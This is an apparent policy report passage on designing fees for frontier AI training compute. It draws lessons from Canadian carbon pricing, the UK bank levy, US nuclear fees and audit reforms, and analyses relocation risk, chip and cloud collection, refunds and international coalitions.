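The two parts of the system had the same prices until 2025, according to REMI Network's *Carbon price refocused on industrial emitters* (2025), yet the government abolished only one of them. The steepness of the schedule therefore can't fully explain the abolition. The two parts differed in the share of emissions people paid for. A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes against a limit of 90,000 owes $950,000 at $95 a tonne, an average of $9.50 per tonne emitted. A charge on every tonne would cost it $9.5 million. In both cases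 it saves $95 by emitting one tonne less, as long as it is over the limit.

A compute fee could work the same way if each developer paid only for FLOP above a free allowance. Like the free allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose, this would give the developer less reason to leave and would not encourage it to train more, but the government would collect much less money.

But the two parts also differed in who paid. Millions of voters paid the fuel charge and saw it at the petrol station. The government tried to soften this by returning the money, and the last rebate was up to $456 for a family of four in Alberta. Even so, Mark Carney, who had said in 2021 that carbon prices needed to be much higher, scrapped the consumer charge soon after he became prime minister. In December 2026 he argued that Canada couldn't reach its climate goals by raising families' costs during global shocks, according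 to WPXI's *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan*.

The two systems differed in who paid, how visible the charge was and how much of the payers' emissions it covered, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences. The comparison also can't show whether voters objected to the $80 they were already paying or to the planned rise to $170. A flat charge of $80 might also have been abolished in a year when living costs were high.

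### A price on paper and a price in the market

The industrial price was weakening before the government lowered it. A plant that emits less than its limit earns credits, which it can sell to one that emits more. In December 2025 Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, let companies invest in their own emissions projects instead of paying, and let some smaller ones opt out of the system. Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026) reports that credits then fell to as little as $17 a tonne, while the official price was still $95. If the plant in the example could cover all its excess emissions with credits at that price, it would pay $170,000 instead of $950,000.

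A briefing by the law firm Blakes, *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*, attributes the low price partly to an actual and expected surplus of credits. Rivers (2026), in *One Federation, Many Prices*, blames the federal standard, whose subjective and opaque test let provinces set limits that were too generous. Ottawa could legally have imposed its own system on Alberta, but the environment minister, Julie Dabrusin, said it had held back to cooperate with the province and stay out of court.

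In May 2026 the two governments agreed on the lower path, which Ottawa then applied to the whole country. In return, Alberta promised a minimum price for credits, starting at $60 in 2030 and rising to $110 in 2040. Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* adds that credits from before the new rule would be exempt, so the old surplus could hold down the price for a while.

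The governments also agreed to issue contracts for difference, which pay a company the gap if the market price falls below a guaranteed one. The contracts protect a company that builds a carbon capture plant if a later government lets the price collapse. They also give governments a reason to prevent a collapse, since it would cost them money. But they solve only a small part of the time consistency problem, because they cover up to 75 million tonnes and the two governments' combined liability is capped at $1.2 billion. That is $16 a tonne if companies use all of the contracts, compared with a gap of $78 between the official price and Alberta's lowest credit price.

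Michael Bernstein, who runs the climate policy group Clean Prosperity and advises the federal government, thought the deal was weaker than the old plan on paper but stronger in practice, because he had never expected the old plan to work. He seems right about Alberta, if the minimum price takes effect. Elsewhere the lower price path only reduced the charge, and Ontario soon took advantage of it.

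Findlay (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Ontario's large industrial electricity users met energy officials in October and warned that their power costs would rise by 147% over three years. Two weeks later the province proposed cutting industrial carbon charges by $800 million between 2027 and 2031, which it expected to add about 0.9 million tonnes of emissions in 2030. The companies wanted $2.8 billion of relief. The timing suggests that they had some influence, though a proposal this detailed probably took longer than two weeks to prepare. In its official notice, the province cited Ottawa's lower minimum, which had made the cut possible, and global economic pressure on industry.

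Carney has so far refused to go further and end industrial carbon pricing. Western Standard's *Carney defends climate agenda following passage of Bill C-39* reports that he rejected calls to do so from Ontario's premier and the car industry, and called the policy's effect on carmakers very marginal. He also said he preferred a price that operates in the market to one that exists only in legislation.

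Alberta's official carbon price fell only after companies had stopped paying anything close to it. A government could likewise keep its published price per FLOP for AI training and still undo the fee by giving developers large free allowances or letting them deduct their spending on safety. Any measure of the fee should therefore track what developers actually pay.

### The UK bank levy

Britain introduced its bank levy in 2011, after the financial crisis. According to *Bank levy*, by the OBR, the country's official budget forecaster, it is an annual charge on some of the debts and equity on a bank's balance sheet, with a lower rate for long-term funding. According to a University of Sheffield briefing, about 30 banks paid the levy, and the five largest paid 70% of the total. The levy therefore depended on a few big companies, as a fee on frontier training would.

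TUC's *Bank taxation*, a trade union paper, recounts how the government gradually raised the rate over the next few years. The main rate reached 0.21% in April 2015. That month HSBC, which was based in London but did most of its business elsewhere, announced that it would review where to have its headquarters. After a general election in May, the government announced in July that it would cut the levy every year until 2021.

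*Summer budget... more than we had expected*, a summary by the accounting firm Mazars, lists the new rates: 0.18% in 2016, 0.17% in 2017, 0.16% in 2018, 0.15% in 2019, 0.14% in 2020 and 0.10% in 2021. From 2021, British banks would also stop paying on their overseas subsidiaries. The government introduced an 8% surcharge on bank profits in the same budget.

The change in overseas coverage mattered most for a bank considering leaving Britain. A bank with its headquarters in Britain paid the levy on its worldwide balance sheet, while a foreign bank paid only on its British operations. A bank could therefore stop paying on its overseas operations by moving its headquarters abroad. The table shows the effect, in millions of pounds a year, on an invented bank with £100 billion of taxable liabilities in Britain and £200 billion elsewhere, ignoring allowances and the lower rate.

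| Year and main rate | Levy if it stays | Levy if it moves its headquarters | Saved by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, 0.21% | 630 | 210 | 420 |
| 2020, 0.14% | 420 | 140 | 280 |
| 2021, 0.10%, British operations only | 100 | 100 | 0 |

By 2021 the levy gave the bank no reason to move its headquarters. The bank could still cut its bill by shrinking its British business, as it could before. Because the relief came late, a bank had to stay based in Britain for more than five years to receive all of it. In Ray's theory of self-enforcing agreements, late rewards keep the less reliable party from leaving.

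HSBC's review explains the change in coverage fairly well, and Mazars says directly that the purpose was to counter threats to relocate. The review explains the rate cuts less well, because they also helped banks that did nearly all their business in Britain and could hardly leave. If the government had only wanted to keep HSBC, it could have changed the coverage sooner and left the rate alone. It also gave other reasons, including new banking rules. In April it had justified a higher levy partly by the banks' return to profit, so their recovery alone can't explain why it was cutting the levy three months later.

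The banks as a whole didn't receive a tax cut at first. The official estimates in *Bank Corporation Tax surcharge* combine the surcharge with the changes to the levy.

| Financial year | Expected change in revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 0 |
| 2016–17 | +415 |
| 2017–18 | +555 |
| 2018–19 | +365 |
| 2019–20 | +225 |
| 2020–21 | +105 |

The government expected to collect about £1.7 billion more over the period than it would have without the changes. But the forecast ended only three months after the largest cut and the new coverage took effect in January 2021. The gain had shrunk to £105 million by then and could easily have turned into a loss the following year.

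The surcharge moved part of the burden from large international banks to smaller ones. The levy applied only to banks with more than £20 billion of liabilities, while the surcharge exempted up to £25 million of profit for each group. A medium-sized bank with £10 billion of liabilities and £125 million of profit owed no levy but now owed an £8 million surcharge, and it had no overseas headquarters it could threaten to move to. Profits from British operations are also harder to move than a head office. The government had therefore replaced part of a charge that mobile banks could reduce by moving abroad with a charge they would still owe if they moved.

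In February 2016 HSBC decided to stay in London. It might have stayed even with the levy at 0.21%, since moving a bank's head office is expensive and the levy was one consideration among many, so its decision doesn't prove that the concession worked. The bank had nothing to lose by letting the government worry that it would leave, and neither would an AI developer. A fee on AI training would have fewer payers than the levy, so each developer's threat to leave would put a larger share of the revenue at risk.

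### Nuclear plants sharing a regulator's bill

The bank levy rose because the government decided to raise it, but a fee meant to cover a fixed cost can rise without any such decision if some of the payers leave. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long charged most of its budget to the companies it regulates. The Federal Register's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015) gives a budget of $1,015 million for that year. After removing $20 million of exempt items, the NRC had to recover 90% of the rest, or $895.5 million. It collected about a third of this by billing for specific work at $268 an hour, and most of the remainder as annual fees from 99 operating reactors.

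In a smaller, invented example of the danger, ten plants split a $50 million budget equally, so each owes $5 million. Seven are very profitable. The other three would make $4.8 million, $5.3 million and $6 million a year before paying the fee.

| Plants open | Fee for each ($ million) | Plant that closes next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | The one making 4.8 |
| 9 | 5.56 | The one making 5.3 |
| 8 | 6.25 | The one making 6.0 |
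| 7 | 7.14 | None |

Only one plant was losing money at the original fee. The other two closed because earlier closures had raised the fee, and the remaining plants paid 43% more. If the regulator had cut its budget by $5 million after the first closure, the fee would have stayed at $5 million and the other two plants would have stayed open.

American reactors don't seem to have closed in this way. A large reactor might produce 8 million megawatt-hours a year and sell them at $30 each, for $240 million in revenue. A fee of about $5 million would be roughly 2% of that, which could only matter to a plant already close to shutting. People in the industry usually blame the closures of the 2010s on cheap natural gas and expensive repairs.

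The NRC's budget was also less fixed than the one in the example. Annual reactor fees fell by 3.8% in 2015. They were due to fall again in 2016, largely because the agency's budget had dropped to $1.002 billion, as ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) reported. The budget dropped partly because the agency had less work. By 2020 the annual fee was $4.62 million per reactor, according to FindLaw. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuke Fees for 2026* (2026) gives a proposed fee of $5.55 million for 2026, about 20% more than in 2020. Consumer prices rose faster over the same period.

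Federal regulations (eCFR) require the owner of a shut reactor to keep paying an annual fee as long as spent fuel remains on the site, though the fee is much lower than for a running reactor. A similar rule could apply to a developer that stopped training but still held a model dangerous enough to need guarding. This would keep some money coming in for inspectors. But as Fudenberg and Koh identified, a developer has less reason to stop if it must keep paying afterwards, so the remaining fee would have to be small.

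The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain exempt activities, from fees starting in fiscal 2021. To limit increases, Congress also capped the annual fee for an operating reactor, as far as practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation. The NRC can waive this cap for a year if it tells Congress that the cap may compromise safety or security.

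In the ten-plant example, a cap of $5 million would leave the regulator with $45 million after the first closure. It would have to cut its spending by $5 million or get the money from taxpayers or other licence holders. The cap ends the chain of closures by moving the risk from the plants to the regulator. The real cap doesn't appear to have had this effect yet. The 2015 fee was about $5 million and prices have risen by around a third since then, so the cap should now be well above $6 million, while the proposed fee is $5.55 million.

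An AI regulator would be more exposed to departures because it would have so few payers. When one of 99 reactors closes, the others owe about 1% more, but if one of five developers left, the other four would owe 25% more. On an oversight budget of $10 million, that is only another $500,000 each. The increase would become serious if the government used the same method to recover a much larger sum, such as the cost of a public computing centre. The government could limit the increase by setting a cap in advance and agreeing who would cover any shortfall.

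### Small auditors after 2002

Nuclear fees seem to have had little effect on who stayed in business. A much larger exit followed the American audit reforms of 2002, though most of the new cost there was not a fee. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect the firms that audit publicly listed companies. Until then, accountants had mostly reviewed each other's work. A firm that didn't want to be inspected could give up its listed clients and go on auditing private companies, much as an AI developer could stay below a compute threshold.

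DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 audit firms that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). All of them had fewer than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, place these exits between 2002 and 2004.

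DeFond and Lennox then compared the quality of the firms that left with that of the firms that stayed. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided their profession's voluntary peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and they had drawn more serious criticism in peer reviews and inspection reports. After they left, their clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a going concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had improved audits by giving low-quality firms a reason to leave.

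A fee alone would probably have had a different effect, because whether a firm can afford a fee depends on its earnings, while the cost of an inspection also depends on the quality of its work. For example, two small audit firms, one careful and one careless, might each make $100,000 a year from listed clients. An inspection costs each firm $40,000 in staff time, and the careless one must spend another $80,000 fixing what the inspectors find, so it leaves and the careful one stays. With a flat fee of $40,000, both would stay, and with a fee above $100,000, both would leave.

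A firm's size still matters under inspection, though. If the careful firm had only two listed clients and made $30,000 from them, it would leave too. DeFond and Lennox found that quality was lower among the firms that left, but some good small firms may well have left with them.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about cause. The reform applied to every auditor of listed companies at once, so there was no similar group of unaffected American firms for comparison. Inspections began in 2003, so any firm that left in 2002 must have been reacting to the prospect of inspections, to other parts of the law or to the scandals. A firm that already planned to leave also had little reason to obey PCAOB rules, so its violations may partly reflect its decision to leave rather than poor work.

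The new auditors' treatment of the clients is better evidence, because they treated the same companies differently. But a new auditor may be cautious with any client it doesn't know, and auditors had good reason to be more cautious after Enron. The increase in warnings also doesn't show that they became more accurate. The peer reviews are harder to explain in other ways, because they reflect work done before the firms left. Together, the evidence makes it likely that the firms that left were worse on average, but it doesn't show how much of the exit was due to inspections.

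### Who leaves and who gets the law changed

The payers in these cases reacted in quite different ways, and only the auditors clearly left in large numbers.

| Case | What payers did | What happened to the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's fuel charge | Millions of households had little way to avoid it except by using less fuel | Ended by regulation, with five increases still to come after the cancelled one |
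| Canada's industrial price | Some Alberta firms opted out or bought cheap credits; others lobbied | Lower path from 2026 |
| UK bank levy | HSBC reviewed its headquarters and stayed | Lower rate and narrower coverage, with a new tax on profits |
| US nuclear fees | Some reactors closed, mostly for other reasons | Capped at the 2015 level plus inflation |
| US audit reforms | More than 600 small firms gave up listed clients | No retreat over these exits |

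Bargaining power may explain why some payers left and others got new terms. A small audit firm with three listed clients couldn't expect Congress to rewrite a law to keep it, and its clients could find another auditor. Canadian households couldn't leave, but they could vote. HSBC could expect the British government to listen because it paid a large share of the levy and employed many people in London.

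Frontier developers resemble HSBC much more than they resemble the auditors. There are few of them, each would pay a large part of any fee, and governments want their data centres and the jobs around them. A developer that objects to the next increase would probably ask for a lower one before moving, so the first sign of trouble would be a change in the schedule rather than a departure. If the fee also applied to hundreds of smaller companies, they might quietly stop training above the threshold, as the auditors gave up their listed clients.

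Counting the firms that left would therefore understate how much a fee had failed. None of Britain's big banks left over the levy, but by 2021 the levy's main rate was less than half its 2015 level. Most of Canada's industrial emitters also stayed, but Alberta's credits fell to less than a fifth of the official price.

Four cases can't show how often rising charges last, and these four are well known partly because something went wrong. Few people study a fee that rises slightly each year without causing argument. The nuclear fee is the closest of the four to that kind of fee. It was a small part of the payers' costs and rose more slowly than prices. Canada's fuel charge was large enough for people to notice, and the government announced each increase years in advance. That gave businesses time to plan, but it also let opponents campaign against the next increase every spring.

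## Moving abroad, and rules that make moving less attractive

Opponents of taxing computing power often argue that AI development would move abroad. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, writes that it "would just shift offshore", although that passage is about tax rates close to 100%. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has warned, more mildly, that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Neither says how high the tax would have to be to cause such a move.

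A developer could move its headquarters, computers, researchers or sales. HSBC reviewed only where to put its head office, but a fee on training would depend on where the computers are. A developer could avoid the fee by training abroad and leaving everything else at home.

### Where the computers are

A developer that wanted to move its largest training run abroad this year would struggle to find enough computing power, because most of it is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

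Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries to find out what determines where companies build. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change to the American site | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
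| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Immediate write-off of equipment ends | 61 |

Speed matters most because each month of delay postpones nearly $200 million in revenue. Getting from project approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Chips cost much the same everywhere and make up most of the investment, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

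Taxes can still change the ranking. In the model, the UAE is already 3.5% more valuable than the United States as a location. A year's delay would cost the owner $543 million and put the United States behind Finland, India and Canada too. A charge that cost the owner the same amount would have the same effect. It would come to about $80 million a year over the site's twelve-year life at a discount rate of 10%, or roughly 3% of the site's initial revenue. The illustrative fee of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP would add about 10% to the cost of training, so a site used only for frontier training would owe considerably more than $80 million a year.

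The UAE comes first in the model, but companies have built mostly in the United States, so something else must be keeping them there. The ranking leaves out security risks in the Gulf. When a prolonged war in the region is included, the UAE falls 7.8% behind the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough for frontier training.

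The cost of delay protects a government only against sudden departures. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5.4 billion, so a developer would pay a $1 billion fee rather than lose a year. But if the government announced successive fees of $1 billion, $5 billion and $25 billion, the developer could start building abroad immediately and have the new site ready in time to avoid the last fee. Announcing fees early helps developers plan, but it also gives them time to move.

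Room abroad may also become easier to find. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large sites announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Developers may never build some of these sites, but if they build most of them, moving will cost less each year, and a rising fee will reach its highest level when leaving is easiest.

### What the American government could stop

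The United States could probably prevent a developer from leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing export controls to stop a company from taking large numbers of chips abroad, and other laws to block the financial transactions it would need. It adds that even a president who favoured chip exports might block a departure, because selling chips makes other countries depend on American companies, while losing a company's headquarters brings no such benefit and is hard to reverse.

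That argument is about a whole company leaving. Export controls do less to stop an American developer from keeping its headquarters in San Francisco and putting its next data centre in a friendly country, because they mainly restrict particular destinations and customers. Even those restrictions have gaps. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing outside China, subject to some restrictions. It also estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power.

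The American government would have to decide to use these powers for the sake of a fee. Britain and Canada couldn't rely on them because their governments don't control the supply of Nvidia's chips, so a developer could leave either country much more easily than it could leave the United States.

### Anthropic's invitations to leave

Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department in 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of whether a frontier lab would move abroad. After the company refused to let the military use its Claude model for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. British officials then drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* sets out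 a step-by-step plan for American allies that want to attract such a company.

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and even its foreign employees lost access, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then an Austrian minister had written to the European Commission proposing that Anthropic establish itself in the EU, with legal certainty, market access and capital (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

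Anthropic seems to have kept its headquarters in San Francisco throughout, although losing its foreign customers would have cost it far more than most of the fees discussed here. Its researchers can move more easily. It had about 200 employees in Britain in the spring, and OpenAI plans to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes both companies taking record amounts of office space there. But these offices are expansions, and the June order showed that researchers abroad can lose access to their own company's models overnight.

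One company's behaviour over a few months is limited evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither Britain nor Austria could have offered it anything like the computing power it used at home. The case suggests that headquarters are hard to move, but it doesn't show where Anthropic would put its next data centre if training at home cost a billion dollars more.

The critics are therefore probably wrong that a small fee would drive developers abroad, or that a large one would do so immediately. Their case is stronger for a large fee announced years in advance, because it could affect where developers build the next generation of data centres.

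### Charging where the customers are

A developer that moves its training abroad leaves its customers behind, so a government could charge it for selling a model in the country, wherever the model was trained. For example, if training took 10²⁶ FLOP and the full fee was $10 million, a country with 30% of the model's sales could collect $3 million whether the training happened there or abroad.

How much a government can charge depends on whether the fee is based on where a model is trained or where it is sold. Suppose a developer makes $60 million a year from customers in the countries that charge the fee and $40 million elsewhere. With a fee on training location, it pays at most what it would cost to train somewhere else. It can avoid a fee on sales only by giving up the $60 million. But its customers would then lose the model, and governments may not be willing to allow that. Austria's letter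 came less than three weeks after Europeans had lost access to two of Anthropic's models.

Faivre and Cen also think that taxes on consumption are harder to escape by relocating. They note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services by having the seller collect the tax at checkout. That works for a percentage of the price, but a charge based on training would also require the government to find out how much computation a foreign developer had used. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A regulator could assume a high figure unless the developer proved a lower one.

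Countries have tried to agree on something similar for company profits. Under Pillar One, a plan negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the largest multinationals would pay some tax where their customers are. The customers' countries could tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue, divided among them in proportion to sales. A company with revenue of $100 billion and profits of $30 billion has $20 billion above that threshold, of which $5 billion would be divided. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax $500 million. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. The plan also wouldn't apply to a developer that made a loss, however large its training runs.

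Any charge on sales would not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research. If such models became important, the government would need to charge for the training or for the computing used for it.

### Collecting from chip sellers and cloud providers

A government could collect the fee from the few companies that supply the computing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so a cloud company could add the fee to their bill.

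Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as ready to use now for monitoring computation. Software can also recognise training from patterns in power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to fool it. Billing records miss in-house computing and cover only one provider at a time. Chips that count their own operations would fill both gaps, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. No method of collection would reach a developer that concealed its training altogether.

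If the charge applied only to data centres at home, cloud companies could build the next ones abroad. A charge on chips could cover those sites too. Nvidia is an American company, so the American government could charge it the same amount for every advanced chip it sold, whether the buyer was in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The tariff in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model adds $172 million to the cost of an American site, which makes foreign sites more attractive. An equal charge on every chip worldwide would leave the ranking of countries mostly unchanged.

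Developers would then need another source of chips to escape the charge. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so the charge would have to cover those too.

The main drawback of a chip charge is that it covers far more than frontier training. Frontier developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If frontier training used a tenth of the chips, $9 of every $10 collected would come from other uses unless the government gave refunds.

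The buyer pays a chip charge once, before any training, so it works like a front-loaded fee. But companies replace chips every three to six years, and each replacement would bring another payment. If the government announced that the rate would rise, companies would buy early and either store the chips or run them for longer, just as the oil owners in Sinn's argument would pump early.

### Charging developers to leave, or paying them to stay

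A charge on leaving directly raises the developer's cost of moving. In the earlier four-period example, any moving cost above 2 was enough to keep the developer paying. When a company moves assets or its tax residence out of an EU country, that country already taxes the increase in value that built up before the move. A company moving within the EU can pay over five years.

It would be hard to say when an AI developer owed the charge, because it could keep its headquarters where they were while letting its old data centre run down and training each new model in the UAE. A law could tie the charge to the share of a developer's training done abroad, but the developer could argue that it had expanded there for other reasons. Valuing a model that nobody has sold would also lead to disputes.

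Like a large entry fee, an exit charge would tempt the government to raise later fees above the schedule. The law could cancel the exit charge automatically if the fee rose above its announced level. The charge would then discourage developers from moving abroad, and the risk of losing it would discourage the government from exceeding the schedule.

The government could instead return the fee revenue to the developers that stay, as Sweden has done since 1992 with its charge on nitrogen oxides from large boilers. Sweden returns nearly all the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so a plant that pollutes less than average for its output gets back more than it pays.

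Suppose three developers use 50, 100 and 150 units of computation and pay $1 million a unit. The government divides the $300 million equally among them.

| Computation used (units) | Fee paid ($ million) | Refund ($ million) | Net gain or cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 100 | −50 |

The smallest developer now has a good reason to stay, and the largest would save only $50 million by leaving instead of $150 million. But the refund also weakens the fee. If a developer uses one more unit, it pays another $1 million and gets a third of it back, so the real price is about $667,000. The real price would be $800,000 with five developers and $500,000 with two. Sweden avoids most of this problem because it has many plants. A refund in proportion to computation would cancel the fee. The government would also need to keep part of the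 revenue to pay for inspectors.

### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

If every country charged the same fee, a developer would gain nothing by moving. For this reason, Faivre and Cen suggest that governments coordinate. But a government could benefit from the others' restraint without charging a fee itself, and nobody can force it to join.

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) shows how serious this problem is. In his model, identical countries decide whether to sign an agreement to cut pollution. Those that sign choose the cuts that are best for the group, and the others do what is best for themselves. The agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that an agreement usually can't hold more than a few members when cooperation would achieve much more than acting separately,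 though it can have many when cooperation would achieve only a little more.

A simple model with ten countries shows why. Each unit of restraint, such as slower training, in any country is worth 1 to every country. A country that holds back by *q* units gives up *q*²/2.

| Countries in the agreement | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
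| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

All ten countries would be much better off in a full agreement. But if one left, the other nine would still hold back by 9 units each, and the departing country's payoff would be 81.5 instead of 50. With three members, a country gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. A fourth country won't join, because it would get 14 as a member and already gets 15.5 as an outsider. The agreement therefore stops at three countries, and total restraint is 16 units out of a possible 100.

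In Barrett's model, the only punishment for leaving an agreement is that the remaining members relax their own restraint a little. They can't credibly threaten to give it up entirely, because that would hurt them too. The model also assumes that countries can't attract one another's factories. If AI developers can move, a country outside the agreement gets new data centres as well as the benefit of everyone else's caution, so the temptation to stay out is greater.

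Pillar Two of the OECD plan, a minimum tax on company profits, removes the gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates. The largest multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they operate. If one country charges only 9%, other countries can collect the missing 6 points. The low rate then attracts no companies, and the country loses revenue it could have collected. A minimum training fee could work the same way, with customers' countries collecting any part of the minimum that the host country had not charged.

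More than 140 countries committed to the OECD plan, but Pillar Two will go ahead without applying to American multinationals, according to Windfall Trust. A training fee with the same exception would fail, since most of the leading developers are American. Still, the plan shows that countries can write detailed rules for a common minimum and start using them without every large economy taking part.

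### Nordhaus's club

William Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs* (2015), proposed a club of countries that would punish non-members. Each member would keep its carbon price at or above an agreed level, for instance $25 a tonne, using either a tax or permits. All members would put the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. A country would then compare the cost of cutting its emissions with the cost of the tariff.

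Nordhaus tested this in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much would last. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most or all of the regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff brought in far fewer.

When the carbon price rises, the penalty stays the same, but the cost of membership grows much faster than the price. If each further cut in emissions costs steadily more than the last, doubling the price doubles the cuts and quadruples their cost. If a club raised its carbon price from $25 to $100, its members would bear 16 times the cost, while the tariff that deters them from leaving would stay the same. A club for AI training could have the same problem if its fee rose every year.

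Nordhaus preferred the uniform tariff to a tax on the carbon content of imports, because the carbon in each product is complicated to work out and much of a country's pollution comes from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own homes. He acknowledged that his tariff would need changes to international trade law.

Denying a country access to chips might be a better punishment for undercutting the fee than a tariff on its cars and clothes, which have little to do with data centres. The companies that make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them are in a few countries, including the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If these countries formed a club, they could refuse to supply any host that undercut the fee. Their companies would lose sales, and the excluded countries would have another reason to develop their own chips.

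### Europe's border charge on carbon

The EU chose the approach Nordhaus had rejected. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism applies the European carbon price to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. At first importers only had to report emissions, but since 1 January 2026 they have owed money for them. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the EU deducts it from what the importer owes.

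The charge rises on a schedule from 2026 to 2034, as the EU removes free pollution permits from European factories. For a product that exactly meets the EU's emissions benchmark, importers pay for 2.5% of the emissions in 2026, 10% in 2028, 48.5% in 2030 and 100% in 2034. At a carbon price of €75, the charge on a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would be €3.75 in 2026 and €150 in 2034.

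It is too early to say whether the charge keeps factories in Europe. Importers can't buy the certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027, so the EU has not yet collected any money. The EU exempts anyone importing less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. It estimates that this exempts about 90% of importers, while the charge still covers 99% of the emissions. A charge on foreign AI models would be simpler to administer, since only a few companies sell frontier models.

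Some neighbours have moved towards the European system. Britain and the EU agreed in 2025 to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would exempt each side's goods from the other's border charges. In the same year, Turkey passed a law to create its own carbon market. A country that sells steel to Europe may as well collect the carbon price itself, because its producers will otherwise pay the EU. But Turkey had been preparing its market for years, so the border charge was probably not the only reason for the law.

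The United States instead got a concession in a joint trade statement in August 2025. After Washington raised concerns about American companies, the European Commission promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge. The EU could expect similar pressure over a charge on American AI models, because almost all the payers would be American.

### Fee schedules that a coalition could keep

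Suppose several countries charge the same training fee and each hosts an equal share of the training. Each country cares only about revenue and values next year's revenue at 85% of this year's. If one charges slightly less, all the developers move there for a year. The others then cut their own fees, and the competition continues until no country collects anything.

In a coalition of ten countries, one that undercuts the others collects ten times its usual revenue for one year. If it keeps to the agreement and revenue stays constant, its present and future revenue is worth only 6.7 times one year's revenue, so it undercuts. In a coalition of six, undercutting would bring in only six times its usual revenue, so it keeps to the agreement. The result depends on how revenue changes over time.

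| Revenue from the fee | Value of keeping the agreement, in years of current revenue | Largest coalition that holds | Largest if undercutting stays secret for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% a year | 4.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Constant | 6.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Rises by 10% a year | 15.4 | 15 | 7 |

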